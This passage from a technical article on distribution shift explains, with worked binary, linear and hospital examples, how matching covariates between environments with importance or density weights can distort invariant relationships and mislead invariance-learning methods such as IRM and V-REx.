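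Under that definition, whether a design is informative depends on the model. For example, a health survey might include patients with chest-clinic appointments more often than others. This design is not informative for a model that predicts cancer from both smoking and appointments, because the chance of inclusion depends only on covariates in the model. It is informative for a model that uses smoking alone, because patients with appointments are more likely to have cancer. Similarly, naive weights preserve p_2(y given x) but can change p(y given x_inv).

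Survey statisticians usually correct for selection by weighting each respondent by the inverse of the inclusion probability. In covariate matching, the unweighted data already have the correct p(y given x_inv). The matching weights act as inclusion probabilities and introduce the kind of selection bias that survey weights remove.

### The harmless factor and the harmful one

The naive weight is a product of two ratios:

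w(x) = [p_1(x_inv) / p_2(x_inv)] × [p_1(x_spu given x_inv) / p_2(x_spu given x_inv)]

The first factor corrects for a different mix of invariant features, such as a different share of smokers. It is constant among cases with the same x_inv, so it comes out of both expectations in the identity and cancels, leaving q(y given x_inv) unchanged.

Call the second ratio s(x). It compares how common a spurious value is in the two environments among cases with the same x_inv. Its average in environment 2 at any x_inv is 1, because

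Σ p_2(x_spu given x_inv) s(x) = Σ p_1(x_spu given x_inv) = 1

The identity for naive weights therefore simplifies to

q(y given x_inv) = p(y given x_inv) E[s given x_inv, y]

It also follows that the average naive weight at each x_inv is exactly the first ratio. The spurious features only add variation around this average, and the part of that variation related to the label causes the harm.

Under the data model, such a relation is to be expected. The share of each spurious value at a given x_inv is

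p_e(x_spu given x_inv) = Σ p(y given x_inv) p_e(x_spu given y)

with the sum over labels. Only the last factor varies between environments. So s(x) can differ from 1 only if the environments differ in how x_spu depends on the label, as when two hospitals have different referral practices. A changed referral practice alters the frequency of appointments, and appointments are also informative about cancer, so cases with different labels tend to receive different values of s.

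Matching fewer covariates can do more harm than matching all of them. Suppose the two hospitals have the same referral practice, but hospital 1 has more smokers and hence more cancer and more appointments. Weights for the full input then reduce to the ratio for smoking and do no harm. But if the analyst matches only the share of patients with appointments, hospital 2's patients with appointments count for more, and its weighted cancer rate rises among both smokers and non-smokers.

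### Weighting as selection on a common effect

In large samples, weighting is equivalent to discarding records. If we divide every weight by the largest one and keep each record with the resulting probability, the remaining records have the distribution q. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* uses a special case in which weights are positive up to a threshold and zero above it, and notes that this amounts to conditioning on being below the threshold. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, likewise describe selection as a rejection step that follows the causal process generating the data. The theory of selection bias therefore applies to weighted data.

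Selecting on a common effect of two independent causes can make them dependent in the selected sample. The common effect is called a collider because two causal arrows meet at it. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model of Hollywood in which talent and friendliness are independent and both contribute to fame. If only people with above-average fame remain in Hollywood, an unfriendly person there is probably talented, so the best linear prediction of talent among those who remain falls by about a quarter of a unit for each unit of friendliness.

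Their second example is closer to covariate matching. In US data from 1991, the infants of smokers had a higher risk of death than those of non-smokers overall, but a lower risk among infants with low birth weight. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that smoking is one cause of low birth weight and that other, more dangerous conditions are also causes. A small infant whose mother does not smoke is then more likely to have one of those conditions than one whose mother smokes. In a linear version of this model, smoking and the other conditions are independent overall, but at a fixed birth weight each extra unit of smoking goes with half a unit less of the other risk. Comparing smokers' and non-smokers' infants at equal birth weights thus creates a difference in other risks between the two groups.

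Matching the hospitals on appointments has the same structure. The environment and the label both influence x_spu, so x_spu is a collider. In the original data, two paths connect the environment to the label. Holding x_inv fixed blocks the path through x_inv, and the path through x_spu is already blocked by the collider. Weights that depend on x_spu select on the collider and open the second path. Holding x_inv fixed does not close it, so the label now depends on the environment given x_inv. Hospital 2 refers fewer of its cancer patients, and the weights can raise its appointments to hospital 1's level only by giving extra weight to a group with a high cancer rate.

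The identity has a graphical counterpart. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains a theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues (2014) that selected data alone are enough to recover the distribution of y given some variables t if and only if the causal graph makes y independent of selection given t. Within environment 2, this condition holds when t is the whole input, because y affects selection only through x_spu, but it fails when t is x_inv. The graphical condition is stricter than the identity because it has to cover every distribution compatible with the graph. In a particular distribution, the average weights for the different labels could be equal by coincidence even when the graphical condition fails.

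In epidemiology, *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2021) defines two conditions, either of which rules out selection bias. Under the cohort condition, selection is independent of the disease given the exposure and any measured covariates, and the risk of disease at each level of exposure is the same in the study as in the population. Under the case-control condition, selection may depend on the disease but not on the exposure once the disease is known. The study then gives the wrong risks but can still give the right odds ratio, which is the odds of disease among the exposed divided by the odds among the unexposed.

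Here smoking is the exposure and cancer is the disease. Weights based on smoking alone satisfy the cohort condition. Weights based on appointments alone satisfy the case-control condition, because under the data model appointments are independent of smoking given the diagnosis. These weights multiply the odds of cancer by the same factor for smokers and non-smokers, so the odds ratio stays the same although both risks change. Naive weights depend on smoking and appointments jointly and generally satisfy neither condition, so they can change the odds ratio as well as the risks.

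### Why other weights on all of x do not help

The double weighting of Segovia-Martín and colleagues allows many alternatives to the naive weight. Put α(x) on environment 1 and β(x) on environment 2, with α(x) p_1(x) = β(x) p_2(x), and let m(x) be the covariate distribution that both environments then share. Writing q_1 and q_2 for the two weighted distributions, the calculation from before gives

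q_2(y given x_inv) − q_1(y given x_inv) = Σ m(x_spu given x_inv) [p_2(y given x) − p_1(y given x)]

As with the weighted losses, α and β affect only how much each difference counts, here through m. Importance weighting sets m to p_1, robust weighting sets it to p_2, and density weighting makes it proportional to the product p_1 p_2. Unless the differences average to zero under the chosen m, the relationship of y to x_inv differs between the weighted environments.

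Density weighting can make the environments disagree more than importance weighting does. It reweights both environments, so the original relationship can change in both, and it puts most of the weight on inputs that are common in both. At the two hospitals, these are patients without appointments. Hospital 1 refers nearly all its cancer patients, so few patients in this group have cancer, whereas hospital 2 leaves half of its cancer patients in the group. With the referral rates given earlier, the weighted cancer rates among smokers are about 2% at hospital 1 and 6% at hospital 2, compared with 10% and 12% under importance weighting.

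Applying the same weight function w(x) to both environments is not enough to preserve the invariance, because the environment affects x_spu directly as well as through the choice of weights. With the same w(x) at both hospitals, the average weight of a cancer patient would still depend on how many cancer patients have appointments, which differs between the hospitals. A shared selection rule does help in a related problem. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) considers selection on a common effect of a treatment and an outcome. Its procedure reports confounding whether or not there is any if the selection mechanism varies between environments, and keeping the mechanism constant removes that source of false alarms.

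Stabilising the weights does not solve the problem, for a similar reason. A capped weight or a weight raised to a power λ is still a function of all of x. Setting λ = 0 makes every weight 1, which preserves the invariant relationship but leaves the inputs unmatched.

### The objection that the mechanism is intact

Smoking causes cancer in the same way at both hospitals before and after the analyst computes the weights, and the function that gives the invariant prediction is unchanged. It may therefore seem wrong to say that weighting destroys an invariant relationship.

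Chen and colleagues show how this fits with the change in the data. They write a causal model as a set of functions plus a distribution for the unobserved causes. To describe a selected group, they keep the functions that generate the remaining variables and replace the distribution of the unobserved causes with their distribution given selection. In one of their examples, a mechanic sees only cars that failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose each fails independently 10% of the time. Among the mechanic's cars, the starter is always faulty when the battery is good, but only 10% of the time when the battery is dead. Battery and starter are therefore strongly related among these cars, even though the rule for starting a car has not changed.

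Suppose that cancer in the hospital example depends on smoking and on an unobserved susceptibility. The weights favour smokers with appointments, who are more often susceptible, so susceptibility is distributed differently among hospital 2's weighted smokers than among its actual smokers. The function that determines cancer from smoking and susceptibility is unchanged, but it is applied to a different group of people. Chen and colleagues also warn against using a model of a selected group to predict the effects of intervening on anything that influences selection. Smoking influences selection both through the weights and through cancer and appointments, so the weighted data are unreliable for predicting what would happen if patients stopped smoking.

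We also cannot interpret q as hospital 2 with a more typical mix of patients. The data model requires every environment to have the same p(y given x_inv), and q violates this requirement where the gap is not zero. A real hospital with hospital 1's patients and referral practice would have hospital 1's p(y given x), whereas q combines hospital 1's appointments with what an appointment implies at hospital 2.

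A learning algorithm trained on the matched data can learn about the mechanism only from those data. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) presents an invariant learning method that shows the effect of matching. Its theory measures how far a set of variables is from invariance by the average squared difference between each environment's mean label given those variables and the pooled mean. For the invariant features, this quantity is zero in the original data, but with two matched environments of equal size, it is a quarter of the average squared gap between their means. The method's guarantees assume that this quantity is zero for the invariant features, so they no longer hold for x_inv, and a penalty designed to exclude spurious features now counts against the invariant ones. Even if the method keeps x_inv, it fits the pooled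 mean, which lies halfway between the two environments' means. For the smokers in the example, the fitted cancer rate would be about 11%, although the actual rate is 10% at both hospitals.

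## Simple examples that expose the failure

The general argument does not show how large the damage can be or what a learning algorithm does with the damaged data. Two small examples, one with binary variables and one with a linear model, give exact answers. In both, x_inv has the same distribution in the two environments, so no reweighting is needed. The joint distribution of all the inputs still differs, however, and an analyst who noticed this might reweight the data to make it match. Any change in the relationship between y and x_inv is then due to the weights.

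### A binary example

In both environments, let x_inv be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y equal x_inv with probability 0.75. The spurious feature x_spu equals y with probability 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2. Kamath and colleagues use this family of distributions as their two-bit version of the coloured digits, with x_spu as the colour. Environment 1 corresponds to the training environment where the colour is wrong 10% of the time, and environment 2 to the test environment where it is wrong 90% of the time.

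There are four possible inputs, or cells. In environment 1, for example, the cell with x_inv = 1 and x_spu = 1 has a share of 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.35. Each cell's weight in environment 2 is its share in environment 1 divided by its share in environment 2.

| x_inv | x_spu | Share in 1 | Share in 2 | Weight on 2 | p(y = 1 given x) in 1 | p(y = 1 given x) in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
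| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 7/3 | 0.964 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 3/7 | 0.250 | 0.964 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 3/7 | 0.750 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 7/3 | 0.036 | 0.750 |

Among cases with x_inv = 1 in environment 2, 30% have x_spu = 1 and 70% have x_spu = 0. Averaging the last column with these shares gives the invariant relationship:

0.3 × 0.250 + 0.7 × 0.964 = 0.75

Matching changes the shares to those of environment 1, which are 70% and 30%, and leaves the last column alone:

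0.7 × 0.250 + 0.3 × 0.964 = 0.464

The exact value is 13/28. By symmetry, p(y = 1 given x_inv = 0) moves from 0.25 to 15/28, or 0.536.

In environment 2, x_spu usually disagrees with the label, so when x_spu and x_inv agree, the label probably differs from both. Such agreement is rare in environment 2 but common in environment 1, so matching more than doubles the weight of these cases. Among cases with x_inv = 1, the average weight is 0.62 for label 1 and 2.14 for label 0. The identity for general weights shows that this dependence of weight on label is the source of harm, and 0.75 × 0.62 again gives 0.464.

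The invariant predictor assigns probability 0.75 to label 1 when x_inv = 1 and 0.25 when x_inv = 0. Its accuracy is 75% in both environments but only 46.4% on the matched data, which is worse than random guessing. Its squared error rises from 0.1875 to 0.330. On the matched data, the most accurate rule based on x_inv alone is to predict the opposite of x_inv.

### Effective sample size gives no clear warning

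Analysts often check importance weights by computing the effective sample size. For environment 2 it is

1 / (0.3 × (7/3)² + 0.7 × (3/7)²) = 0.57

times the actual sample size, so 1,000 examples count for about 568. That is better than in the age example, where the weights were legitimate and 1,000 patients counted for 342. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes a low effective sample size as a symptom of trouble, but cautions that a high one does not guarantee that the weighting works well.

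Other summaries of the weights do not help. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists as alternatives the inverse of the largest weight, after scaling the weights to sum to 1, and the perplexity, which is the exponential of the entropy of the scaled weights. Here they are 43% and 71% of the sample size. Like effective sample size, both depend only on the list of weights, and harmless weights can have the same list. Suppose that x_inv were 1 in 30% of cases in environment 2 and 70% in environment 1, and that the analyst matched x_inv alone. The weights would again be 7/3 for 30% of cases and 3/7 for the rest, so all three measures would be the same. But these weights depend only on x_inv, so by the result in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* they would leave p(y = 1 given x_inv = 1) at 0.75.

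*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) criticizes the usual formula for ignoring both the quantity being estimated and the location of the samples, and for returning to its maximum after resampling. If the analyst drew a new data set from environment 2 with probabilities proportional to the weights, every new example would have equal weight and the formula would give 100%, but the relationship would still be 0.464. Comparing y given x_inv before and after weighting would reveal the problem, but the analyst would already need to know which feature is x_inv.

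### What a search for invariance finds

With only four cells, each representation that IRM can choose amounts to one of 15 ways of grouping the cells. A grouping is invariant if, within each group, p(y = 1) is the same in both environments.

Eleven of the groupings leave at least one cell on its own. These all fail, before and after matching, because no single cell has the same p(y = 1) in both environments and weights based on x cannot change that. The table gives p(y = 1) for each group in the other four groupings.

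| Grouping | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 2, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cells together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x_inv = 1 / x_inv = 0 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.464 / 0.536 |
| x_spu = 1 / x_spu = 0 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.186 / 0.814 |
| x_inv = x_spu / x_inv ≠ x_spu | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues checked every subset of the cells and found that three groupings are invariant before matching. Two of these lead to a constant prediction of one half, with a squared error of 0.25. The third, grouping by x_inv, has a squared error of 0.1875, so IRM selects it. Kamath and colleagues also prove that any two environments in this family are enough to identify all its invariant predictors, provided that x_spu agrees with the label at different rates in the two. The data before matching were therefore enough to identify these predictors.

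After matching, grouping by x_inv is no longer invariant. The two remaining groupings both give a prediction of one half for every input, so IRM returns an uninformative model.

V-REx, which penalizes unequal risks across environments, does not recover the invariant predictor after matching. Before matching, the invariant predictor has equal risks and ordinary training on the pooled data also produces it, so V-REx selects it at any penalty strength. The next table gives four predictors and their squared errors on the matched data. The predictions for x_inv = 0 mirror those for x_inv = 1.

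| Predictor | Prediction at x_inv = 1, x_spu = 1 | Prediction at x_inv = 1, x_spu = 0 | Error in 1 | Error in 2, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.330 |
| Ordinary training on the matched data | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.269 |
| V-REx, very strong penalty | 0.564 | 0.65 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The constant predictor beats the invariant one on both parts of the V-REx objective. Its risks are equal, and their sum is 0.5 rather than 0.518, so V-REx ranks it higher whatever the strength of the penalty. The best choice under a very strong penalty is a predictor that uses x_spu. Write p_1(x) and p_2(x) for the two environments' probabilities of label 1 at input x. Because the matched environments have the same inputs and the same overall share of label 1, the squared errors of a predictor f differ by

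R_1(f) − R_2(f) = −2 E[f(x) (p_1(x) − p_2(x))]

Among the predictors that make the penalty zero, the one with the lowest error outputs 0.564 when x_spu is 1 and 0.65 when it is 0. Ordinary training on the same data produces a predictor that doesn't depend on x_spu, so here the penalty introduces the dependence on a spurious feature that it was meant to remove. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* warns that the penalty can force a model to make equally bad predictions in every environment, and it nearly does so on the matched data.

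IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, selects the same predictor as V-REx when its penalty is very strong, so combining the two penalties does not change the selected predictor. The combination does work on unweighted two-bit data, where *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) proves that the predictors satisfying both the equal-risk condition and the IRMv1 condition are exactly the invariant ones. This result fails after matching, because the predictor with values 0.564 and 0.65 satisfies both conditions but is not invariant.

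### Smaller shifts and the choice of direction

A reversal of the spurious relationship is an extreme case. The two training environments of the coloured digits have agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.8. If environment 2 has a rate of 0.8, the matching weights are only 14/13 and 6/7, and p(y = 1 given x_inv = 1) becomes

0.7 × 0.923 + 0.3 × 0.429 = 0.775

This time, matching makes x_inv look more reliable than it is. In the next table, the rate in environment 1 stays at 0.9 and the rate in environment 2 varies. The true value of p(y = 1 given x_inv = 1) is always 0.75.

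| Agreement rate in 2 | Value in 2 after matching it to 1 | Effective sample size of 2 | Value in 1 after matching it to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.775 | 99% | 0.714 |
| 0.7 | 0.781 | 96% | 0.679 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 86% | 0.607 |
| 0.3 | 0.656 | 73% | 0.536 |
| 0.1 | 0.464 | 57% | 0.464 |

The error from matching environment 2 to environment 1 does not grow steadily with the difference between them. It is positive at first, disappears at a rate of 0.5 and then becomes negative. At 0.5, x_spu carries no information about the label in environment 2, so it does not matter how often each value occurs. Matching environment 1 to environment 2 does cause an error at this rate, because x_spu is informative in environment 1. An analyst usually has no principled reason to treat one environment as the reference, yet in this row the choice decides whether the result is 0.75 or 0.607. The effective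 sample size does not track the error either, since it is lower at a rate of 0.5, where there is no error, than at 0.7 or 0.8, where there is some.

A small error is also hard to detect. At a rate of 0.8, it takes about 2,300 cases with x_inv = 1 from each environment for the gap between 0.75 and 0.775 to reach two standard errors. At a rate of 0.1, about 30 are enough.

The gap can still affect what an algorithm learns. With unlimited data, exact IRM excludes x_inv however small the gap is, and again returns the constant predictor. With very strong penalties, IRMv1 and V-REx assign label 1 a probability of 0.86 when both features are 1, but 0.69 when x_inv is 1 and x_spu is 0. If x_spu then reverses and agrees with the label 10% of the time, this predictor has a squared error of 0.243. The invariant predictor's error is still 0.1875, and always predicting one half gives 0.25.

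Kamath and colleagues showed how sensitive such searches are. They took three two-bit environments in which the label differs from x_inv 25% of the time and, to imitate sampling error, changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes to the rates for x_spu. The linear version of IRM found the invariant predictor in the original environments but only a constant predictor in the altered ones. Matching environments with agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.8 moves the relationship by 2.5 percentage points, more than any of these changes.

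Density weighting, which weights each environment by the other's density, fails differently. When computed on both features, it gives the matched environments the same wrong value of p(y = 1 given x_inv = 1). That value is 0.607 with agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.830 with rates of 0.9 and 0.8. In this example the environments match for any pair of rates because x_spu is wrong equally often for both labels. The hospitals' referral rates lacked this symmetry, and density weighting left them with different cancer rates among smokers.

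A search for invariance would then correctly select x_inv, and no comparison of the weighted environments would reveal an error. Accuracy would not suffer if the model only had to choose the more likely label, but any probabilities it reported would be underconfident in the first case and overconfident in the second.

### A linear example

With continuous variables the weights can be unbounded, and a short formula gives the effect of matching. Let x_inv be normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in both environments, and let

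y = x_inv + noise

x_spu = m_e y + noise

where both noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Only m_e differs between environments. This is the linear model for which Wong and colleagues prove their main theorem, with one feature of each type. It is also close to the example from Arjovsky and colleagues in which x_2 is y plus noise, except that there the variances change and the coefficient on y stays at 1.

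The slope of y on x_inv is 1 in every environment. Given both features, the best prediction combines two pieces of evidence about y, each weighted by its precision:

E_e[y given x] = (x_inv + m_e x_spu) / (1 + m_e²)

Matching environment 2 to environment 1 keeps this formula with m_2 but gives x_spu the distribution it has in environment 1, where its mean at a given x_inv is m_1 x_inv. Substituting that mean gives

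E_q[y given x_inv] = x_inv (1 + m_1 m_2) / (1 + m_2²)

so the slope after matching is

1 + m_2 (m_1 − m_2) / (m_2² + 1)

The slope stays at 1 if m_1 = m_2, because the environments are then identical, or if m_2 = 0, because x_spu is then pure noise in environment 2. Exchanging m_1 and m_2 gives the formula for matching environment 1 to environment 2. The table sets m_1 = 1. An effective sample size of 0% means that the weights have infinite variance, so the ratio of effective to actual sample size tends to zero as the data grow.

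| m_2 | Slope in 2 after matching it to 1 | Effective sample size of 2 | Slope in 1 after matching it to 2 | Effective sample size of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 69% | 1.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0% | 0.75 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| −1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

When m_2 = −1, x_inv appears to have no linear effect on y after matching. The weight on environment 2 is exp(x_inv x_spu). A case with both features equal to 2 has a weight of about 55, while one with x_inv = 2 and x_spu = −2, which is far more typical of environment 2, has a weight of 0.018. The mean of the squared weight at a given x_inv is exp(2 x_inv²), and its average over a standard normal x_inv is infinite. In this case the effective sample size does reveal a problem, but only that the estimate is unstable, and the slope would be zero even with perfect estimates.

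The row for m_2 = 0 shows these two problems separately. Matching environment 2 to environment 1 gives the correct slope, but the weights have infinite variance. Matching environment 1 to environment 2 keeps half the effective sample size but halves the slope. An analyst who chose the direction with the better-behaved weights would therefore get the wrong slope.

A search for invariance fails in a different way here than in the binary example. With m_1 = 1 and m_2 = −1, the constant is not the only invariant prediction left after matching. The matched environments disagree about the effect of x_spu on y, so a linear combination of the features is invariant if it is uncorrelated with x_spu. Up to scale there is one such combination, 3 x_inv − x_spu, and the best prediction from it is

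x_inv / 2 − x_spu / 6

This predictor has a lower total error than the constant, so a search restricted to linear representations would choose it. It underestimates the effect of x_inv and gives weight to a feature whose relationship with y is unstable. In a new environment with m = 3, its mean squared error would be 3.28, compared with 1 for the invariant predictor.

Density weighting avoids very large weights but doesn't remove the bias. With m_1 = 1 and m_2 = 0, it gives both environments the same input distribution, in which x_spu has mean x_inv/3 at each x_inv. The slope in environment 1 is therefore (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3. The slope in environment 2 remains 1, because x_spu carries no information about y there. With m_1 = 1 and m_2 = −1, the mean of x_spu is zero at every x_inv, and both slopes are 1/2. Symmetry makes the slopes equal, as in the binary example, but both are wrong.

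An experiment by Wong and colleagues on a two-dimensional version of this model might seem to contradict these results. They trained a linear model with a penalty on differences in weighted risk between environments, using exact densities and starting from the joint density of the invariant and spurious features. This training drove the weight on the spurious feature to zero, whether the model began with equal weights on the two features or relied only on the spurious one. Ordinary training did not drive that weight to zero.

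If the density weights stayed fixed on both features, that penalty would count against the invariant predictor. For m_1 = 1 and m_2 = 0, the predictor's weighted squared error is 0.71 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. In the experiment, however, the weighting changed along with the model. Wong and colleagues report that by the end it used the density of the invariant feature. They note that the two features were easy to separate here and that the outcome would be less clear with data from an unknown distribution.

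## When reweighting leaves invariance intact

The identity for general weights implies that reweighting leaves p(y given x_inv) unchanged exactly when the average weight at each x_inv is the same for every label. This is guaranteed if the weights depend only on x_inv, if the spurious features add no information about y in the weighted environment, or if the environments differ by ordinary covariate shift and the analyst weights one to match the other. Otherwise it can hold only by coincidence. In each case, whether p(y given x_inv) stays the same is a separate question from whether comparing the weighted environments can still expose a spurious feature.

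### Weights that depend only on the conditioning features

Suppose the weight depends on the input only through some summary t, such as a subset of the features, so that w(x) = v(t), with an average of 1. Adding up the weighted distribution over all inputs with the same t gives

q(t, y) = v(t) p(t, y) and q(t) = v(t) p(t)

The factor v(t) cancels when we divide, so q(y given t) = p(y given t) wherever the weight is positive. This is the general result from *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that we used earlier. It also holds for larger sets, because a function of a subset is also a function of any set that contains it.

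The guarantee does not extend to subsets of the features, even when the full set is invariant. In the example with easy and hard cases, weighting environment B by difficulty preserves how the label depends on the cue and difficulty together. But it raises the label's agreement with the cue alone from 79% to 91%, matching environment A, so the cue looks invariant on its own even though it is not.

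### Artificial environments from a single data set

The summary t can also be a model's own prediction. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* uses this to look for a causal predictor when there is only one environment. Reweighting the data by any function of a model's prediction g(x) changes the mix of high and low predictions but keeps the distribution of y given g(x) the same, so each choice of weights creates an artificial environment. The weights change with the model being examined, so they always depend on the right summary.

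As noted earlier, a model has the same risk in all these environments only if its error is constant along its prediction. To check this, it is enough to compare the whole data set with the part where the prediction is at most s, for every threshold s. With R = (y − g(x))², the method measures the discrepancy as

T(g) = average over s of ( E[R 1{g(x) ≤ s}] − E[R] P(g(x) ≤ s) )²

where 1{...} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and s follows the distribution of the model's predictions. Training minimises E[R] + λ T(g). This objective equals the worst-case loss over reweightings along the prediction, minus a cost for weights that change steeply. A larger λ lowers that cost. For large λ the worst case can involve negative weights, and the objective is then only an upper bound for genuine distributions.

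The method assumes that y = g_0(x) + noise, where g_0 is the causal predictor and the noise is independent of g_0(x). The inputs may include effects of y. Under this assumption g_0 has constant error, but other predictors may too. The method therefore also requires that no predictor with constant error makes predictions that correlate with the noise. A single data set is not enough to test this condition.

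That condition fails when all the variables are jointly normal, as in the linear example with x_spu = m y + noise. For m = 1, the least-squares prediction is (x_inv + x_spu)/2. Its error is 0.5 at every predicted value, whereas the invariant predictor's error is 1. The penalty is zero for both, so the method returns the least-squares prediction at any λ. If m then changes to −1, that prediction's error rises to 3.5.

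Binary labels are also usually a poor fit. When the predicted probability t is correct, the average squared error is t(1 − t), which is 0.09 for a group with a 10% cancer rate and about 0.01 for a group with a 1% rate. This difference would increase the penalty even though the model is correct.

The experiments therefore use continuous outcomes, and the simulations use non-normal noise. In the linear simulation, y is twice a causal feature plus noise near −2 or 2. A second feature is half of y plus noise, and the test environments change how it depends on y.

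| Mean squared error | No shift | Sign reversed | Noisier feature | Sign reversed, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
| With penalty, λ = 1,000,000 | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Causal predictor | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |

Results were weaker with a neural network on a nonlinear problem where the causal predictor's error is about 1. The largest error across three shifts fell from 5.01 with ordinary training to 2.30 at λ = 5,000. However, the network was closest to the causal predictor at λ = 100 or 500, and no rule yet exists for choosing λ from data.

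In a third experiment, models predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in single cells, and were tested on 50 environments in which researchers had suppressed some other gene. With no intervention data for training, the penalty reduced the worst error from 1.113 to 0.741. DRIG, a method that penalises extra risk in real intervention environments, had a worst error of 0.993 with one such environment and 0.705 with five. The artificial environments gave about 0.73 in both cases, and combining the two methods gave 0.721 with one real environment and 0.671 with five. So artificial environments helped most where real ones were scarce. All these figures use the penalty strength that did best on the test data, and that strength is unknown in practice.

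### Spurious features that add no information

Any weights on x are harmless if y is independent of x_spu given x_inv in the reweighted environment. Then p_2(y given x) = p(y given x_inv), so averaging over x_spu gives p(y given x_inv) whatever the weights. This is why one direction of matching is harmless in the binary example with an agreement rate of 0.5 and in the linear example with m_2 = 0.

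Whether the condition holds can depend on a small detail of how the data are generated. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, the colour depends on the final label, after the random flips, so it helps to predict the label even when the digit is known. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that colours the digits before the flips. With a flip rate of 25%, a digit from 5 to 9 then has a 75% chance of label 1 whether it is red or green. Colour is still associated with the label overall and can mislead a model, but weights based on colour cannot change the relationship between digit and label.

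### Covariate shift and the loss of contrast

Matching gives environment 2 the input distribution of environment 1 but leaves environment 2's p(y given x) unchanged. If p(y given x) is the same in both environments, the matched environment has the same joint distribution as environment 1, and p(y given x_inv) stays intact. But every other relationship also becomes the same as in environment 1, including those that differed between the environments before matching.

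The effect shows up in a simpler version of the digits that are coloured before the flips, where each digit is just two bits, its class and its colour. The colour matches the class 90% of the time in environment 1, 80% in environment 2 and 10% in a new environment.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 2, matched | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(y = 1 given a digit from 5 to 9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
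| p(y = 1 given red) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Before matching, the difference between 0.70 and 0.65 is a reason to reject colour. After matching, colour looks as invariant as the digit. A model that recognises the digits perfectly would still rely on them, because they give 75% accuracy and colour gives 70%. But if a network identifies the class of a digit correctly only 85% of the time, its accuracy from shape is 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5%. Colour then predicts better, and no difference between the environments remains to rule it out.

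The version of the synthetic-environment method that uses several real environments has the same limitation. It keeps predictors whose error doesn't vary with the prediction within each environment. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* notes that when the environments are identical, this condition is no stricter than the single-environment one, so comparing them can't exclude more predictors.

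Even under covariate shift, an analyst who reweights both environments can get the wrong value of p(y given x_inv) in both. The weighted environments will agree on this value because they share p(y given x) and the distribution of x. Suppose both hospitals refer 95% of their cancer patients and 5% of their other patients to the chest clinic, and differ only in their share of smokers. Density weighting on smoking and appointments then reduces the cancer rate among smokers from 10% to 2.3% at both hospitals, because it gives more weight to the common case of no appointment.

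### Why stable learning can weight on every covariate

Stable learning methods deliberately put weights on all the covariates. They use a single training environment and are meant to generalize to an unknown target. Researchers developed them from about 2018, and *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) supplied a theory for them. The theory assumes ordinary covariate shift, in which p(y given x) is the same in training and use.

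The weights make all the features independent of each other. One way to achieve this is to take

w(x) = p(x_1) p(x_2) ... p(x_d) / p(x_1, x_2, ..., x_d)

A weighted linear regression then selects the features with non-zero coefficients. Xu and colleagues define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set S for which E[y | S] = E[y | x], so once S is known, the remaining features add no information about the mean of y.

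They prove that every feature outside S gets a coefficient of zero. Weights that depend only on x leave E[y given x] unchanged, so the mean of y still depends only on S. The weights also make each feature outside S independent of S, and hence uncorrelated with y. Because the features are also uncorrelated with each other, its coefficient is zero. For each feature in S, some weights of this kind give it a non-zero coefficient, but a particular choice of weights may give it a coefficient of zero.

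The same calculation can be applied to the binary example, which falls outside the theory's assumptions. In environment 1, independence weights give each of the four cells an equal share. They leave the regression coefficients unchanged at 0.714 for x_spu and 0.214 for x_inv. Because x_spu adds information about y in that environment, it belongs to the minimal stable variable set, and the method is correct by that definition to keep it. The definition doesn't exclude x_spu because it is based on only one environment, where nothing indicates that the relationship will change.

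Xu and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data designed to satisfy the assumption. They created spurious correlations by keeping samples in which certain irrelevant features were close to f(S), the noise-free part of y. This selection depends only on x, so it preserves p(y given x), which selection based on y would not have done. With 10,000 training samples, the stable learning methods identified the relevant features better than methods such as the lasso and random forests, although all the methods did worse as the spurious correlation grew stronger.

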